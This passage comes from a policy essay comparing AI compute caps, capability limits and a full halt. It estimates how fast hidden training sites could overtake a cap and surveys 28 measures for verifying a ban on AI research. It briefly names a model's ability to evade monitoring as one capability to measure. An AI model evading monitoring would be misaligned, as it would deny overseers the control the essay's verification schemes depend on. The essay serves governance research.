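| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 chips | 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 chips |
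| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 26,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8,800 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 2,900 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 370 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 980 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 61 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 330 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10 |

The main advantage of a high cap is that only a very large hidden site can break it, and in this example that advantage lasts between one and two years. To prevent legal training runs from reaching the dangerous capability, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as the compute needed for that capability fell. The cap would then drop below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 after about six years at the lower rate or four at the higher one.

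Better hardware would speed this up. If performance per watt kept rising 1.6-fold a year and the owner of a hidden site could keep replacing its chips, a site drawing the same power would catch up after 1.3 years instead of 1.9. Tracking new chips would help prevent those replacements. Better hardware would also make cheating affordable to more people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Together with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this would cut the price of the chips for the dangerous run from about $2.5 billion to about $160 million in two years.

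### Limiting capability instead of compute

Governments could try to avoid repeatedly lowering a compute cap by limiting what models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Because loss measures the result of training, better algorithms wouldn't make such a limit outdated the way they do a FLOP cap.

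But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

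Kaplan also warns that companies would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan would combine several measures, including the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and the share of new model development done by AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes.

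Secrecy would be a problem for such evaluators. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the information could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a rival government would have little reason to accept a lower limit based on evidence it couldn't see. Evaluators also can't test models at hidden sites, so a capability limit would help governments decide where to set the rule at declared sites but wouldn't help inspectors find undeclared ones.

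### Why a halt has the same problem

Everything in the table about hidden sites also applies to a halt. If research continues, a dangerous training run will need less compute over time, whether the legal limit is 10^27 FLOP or zero.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the compute needed for training falls threefold each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor falls threefold too. The threshold in their draft starts at 16 H100-equivalents, so it would reach a single chip after two and a half years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

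A low limit provides a margin at declared sites. If the dangerous run takes 10^27 FLOP today, the compute it needs must fall a thousandfold before someone could lawfully perform it under a limit of 10^24. That would take about six years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and about four if it falls sixfold. A cap of 10^27 provides no margin. But the low limit gives no extra time against a hidden site, whose owner is already ignoring it.

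A halt might also slow the research itself, although much of it needs little computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have produced around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft leaves clusters up to twice that size unmonitored.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the best show their value only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would let any company with enough chips test such a method at the larger scale, whereas a halt would make that test illegal for everyone.

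A simple formula suggests how much this might matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a halt removed 99 percent of research compute and left the labour unchanged, progress would slow to about an eighth of its former speed. The hidden site in the earlier example would then need 15 years to catch up, instead of 1.9. Nobody has tested the formula on such a large cut, so the 15 years is only an illustration. But slower progress could keep a halt verifiable for longer than a high cap, even without a ban on research, provided that hidden sites didn't do much of the research themselves.

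### How to verify a ban on research

Scher's paper examines how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, and lists 28 possible measures in four groups. It leaves open which research governments should forbid.

| Target | Measures | Among the most useful | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering | Research leaves few physical traces |
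| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | Automated review of computer code | Inspectors must confirm that the review covers all the code |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods and for AI models doing research | Hidden chips escape the checks |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research out of the wrong hands | Corporate security is unlikely to stop a powerful state |

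Whistleblowing and intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find secret projects, and governments could start both quickly. Scher suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could also offer asylum to an informant's family.

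Scher favours automated checks at declared companies. An AI system could read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only that a particular program contained a new training method, without showing them the program. Inspectors would need assurance that the company hadn't tricked the system or withheld code from it.

Another promising check is to review every large permitted training run for new methods. A group might develop a method on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large monitored cluster. If inspectors recognised the method as new, they would have evidence of forbidden research even without finding the hidden chips. This wouldn't help if the group also trained in secret.

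Research is harder to observe than a cluster because it needs relatively few chips and data centres, and little else it needs leaves a physical trace. Eight H100s fit in an ordinary room. The forbidden result may be knowledge that someone can remember or send in a message. Researchers also can't easily predict what a project will lead to, so they and inspectors could honestly disagree about whether it was legal.

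People are easier to watch because few have the relevant skills. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, even a reduction to 10 percent would lengthen the hidden site's 1.9 years to 19.

That estimate is speculative, and it becomes less reassuring as AI does more of the research. Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, though he puts the share below half once the growth in research compute is included. If AI can do the research unaided, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, but no researchers who might reveal it. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for a research ban, and is unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify. Badly designed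 measures could also help governments suppress dissent or legitimate science.

### Does a cap need a research ban too?

A government that only wants to slow AI could leave research unrestricted and accept that models trained under the cap will keep improving. Holding capability constant requires repeatedly lowering the cap or restricting research. Lowering the cap works at declared sites, but it doesn't help once a hidden site can perform the dangerous run. A cap then needs the same research restrictions as a halt.

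Restrictions on making training more efficient would probably be harder to enforce under a cap than under a halt. Under a cap, companies would still employ large teams to train models and would have a strong incentive to reduce the compute they need. Inspectors would have to decide whether each code change was routine maintenance or a forbidden improvement. Under a halt, a declared company would have little reason to write new training code, although it could still work on running existing models more efficiently, and some of that work might be useful for training.

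The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead make algorithmic advances public. As backslashN summarises the reasoning, this is safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the advances. Anthropic's figures weaken that assumption. According to another reply in the thread, covert projects would be easier than the AI Futures Project had modelled, so the pause couldn't last as long.

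### Lowering the limit in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their whole agreement at once, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and building up to the full set of restrictions. Countries have usually approached arms control in stages like this, and doing so here would let them start before they were willing to accept a halt.

Each stage takes time, though, and the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. If states spent two years on transparency before restricting anything, the compute needed would fall to a ninth of its original amount at the lower rate and a thirty-sixth at the higher one. More chips would also have spread around the world. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model in the meantime, governments would have to control inference as well. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because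 nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

A cap that starts at 10^27 and falls threefold each year needs six reductions to get close to 10^24. If the United States and China had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each one, they would have only a 53 percent chance of agreeing on all six. Every reduction would also outlaw training runs that companies had been doing legally and had bought chips for.

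Negotiators could improve the odds by making the reductions automatic unless both governments voted to stop them. Neither country could then keep the cap high by refusing to negotiate. But negotiators would have to base the schedule on an assumed rate of progress. If the cap fell threefold a year while the compute needed for training fell sixfold, the cap would be eight times too high after three years. A single discovery like the transformer could also make it too high suddenly.

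A shutdown avoids this series of negotiations at declared sites because it allows no training runs whose size would need to be reduced. But governments would still have to tighten its definition of a large cluster as smaller clusters became dangerous. To last, a shutdown also needs research restrictions from the start.

A staged agreement can tighten some restrictions faster than others. Governments can lower a FLOP limit at a declared site whenever they agree to, because they know where the chips are, but they can't easily recover chips that disappeared before anyone counted them or withdraw a training method that researchers have already published. An agreement that began with a fairly high cap would therefore stay verifiable for longer if its early stages focused on registering chips and restricting the most dangerous research.
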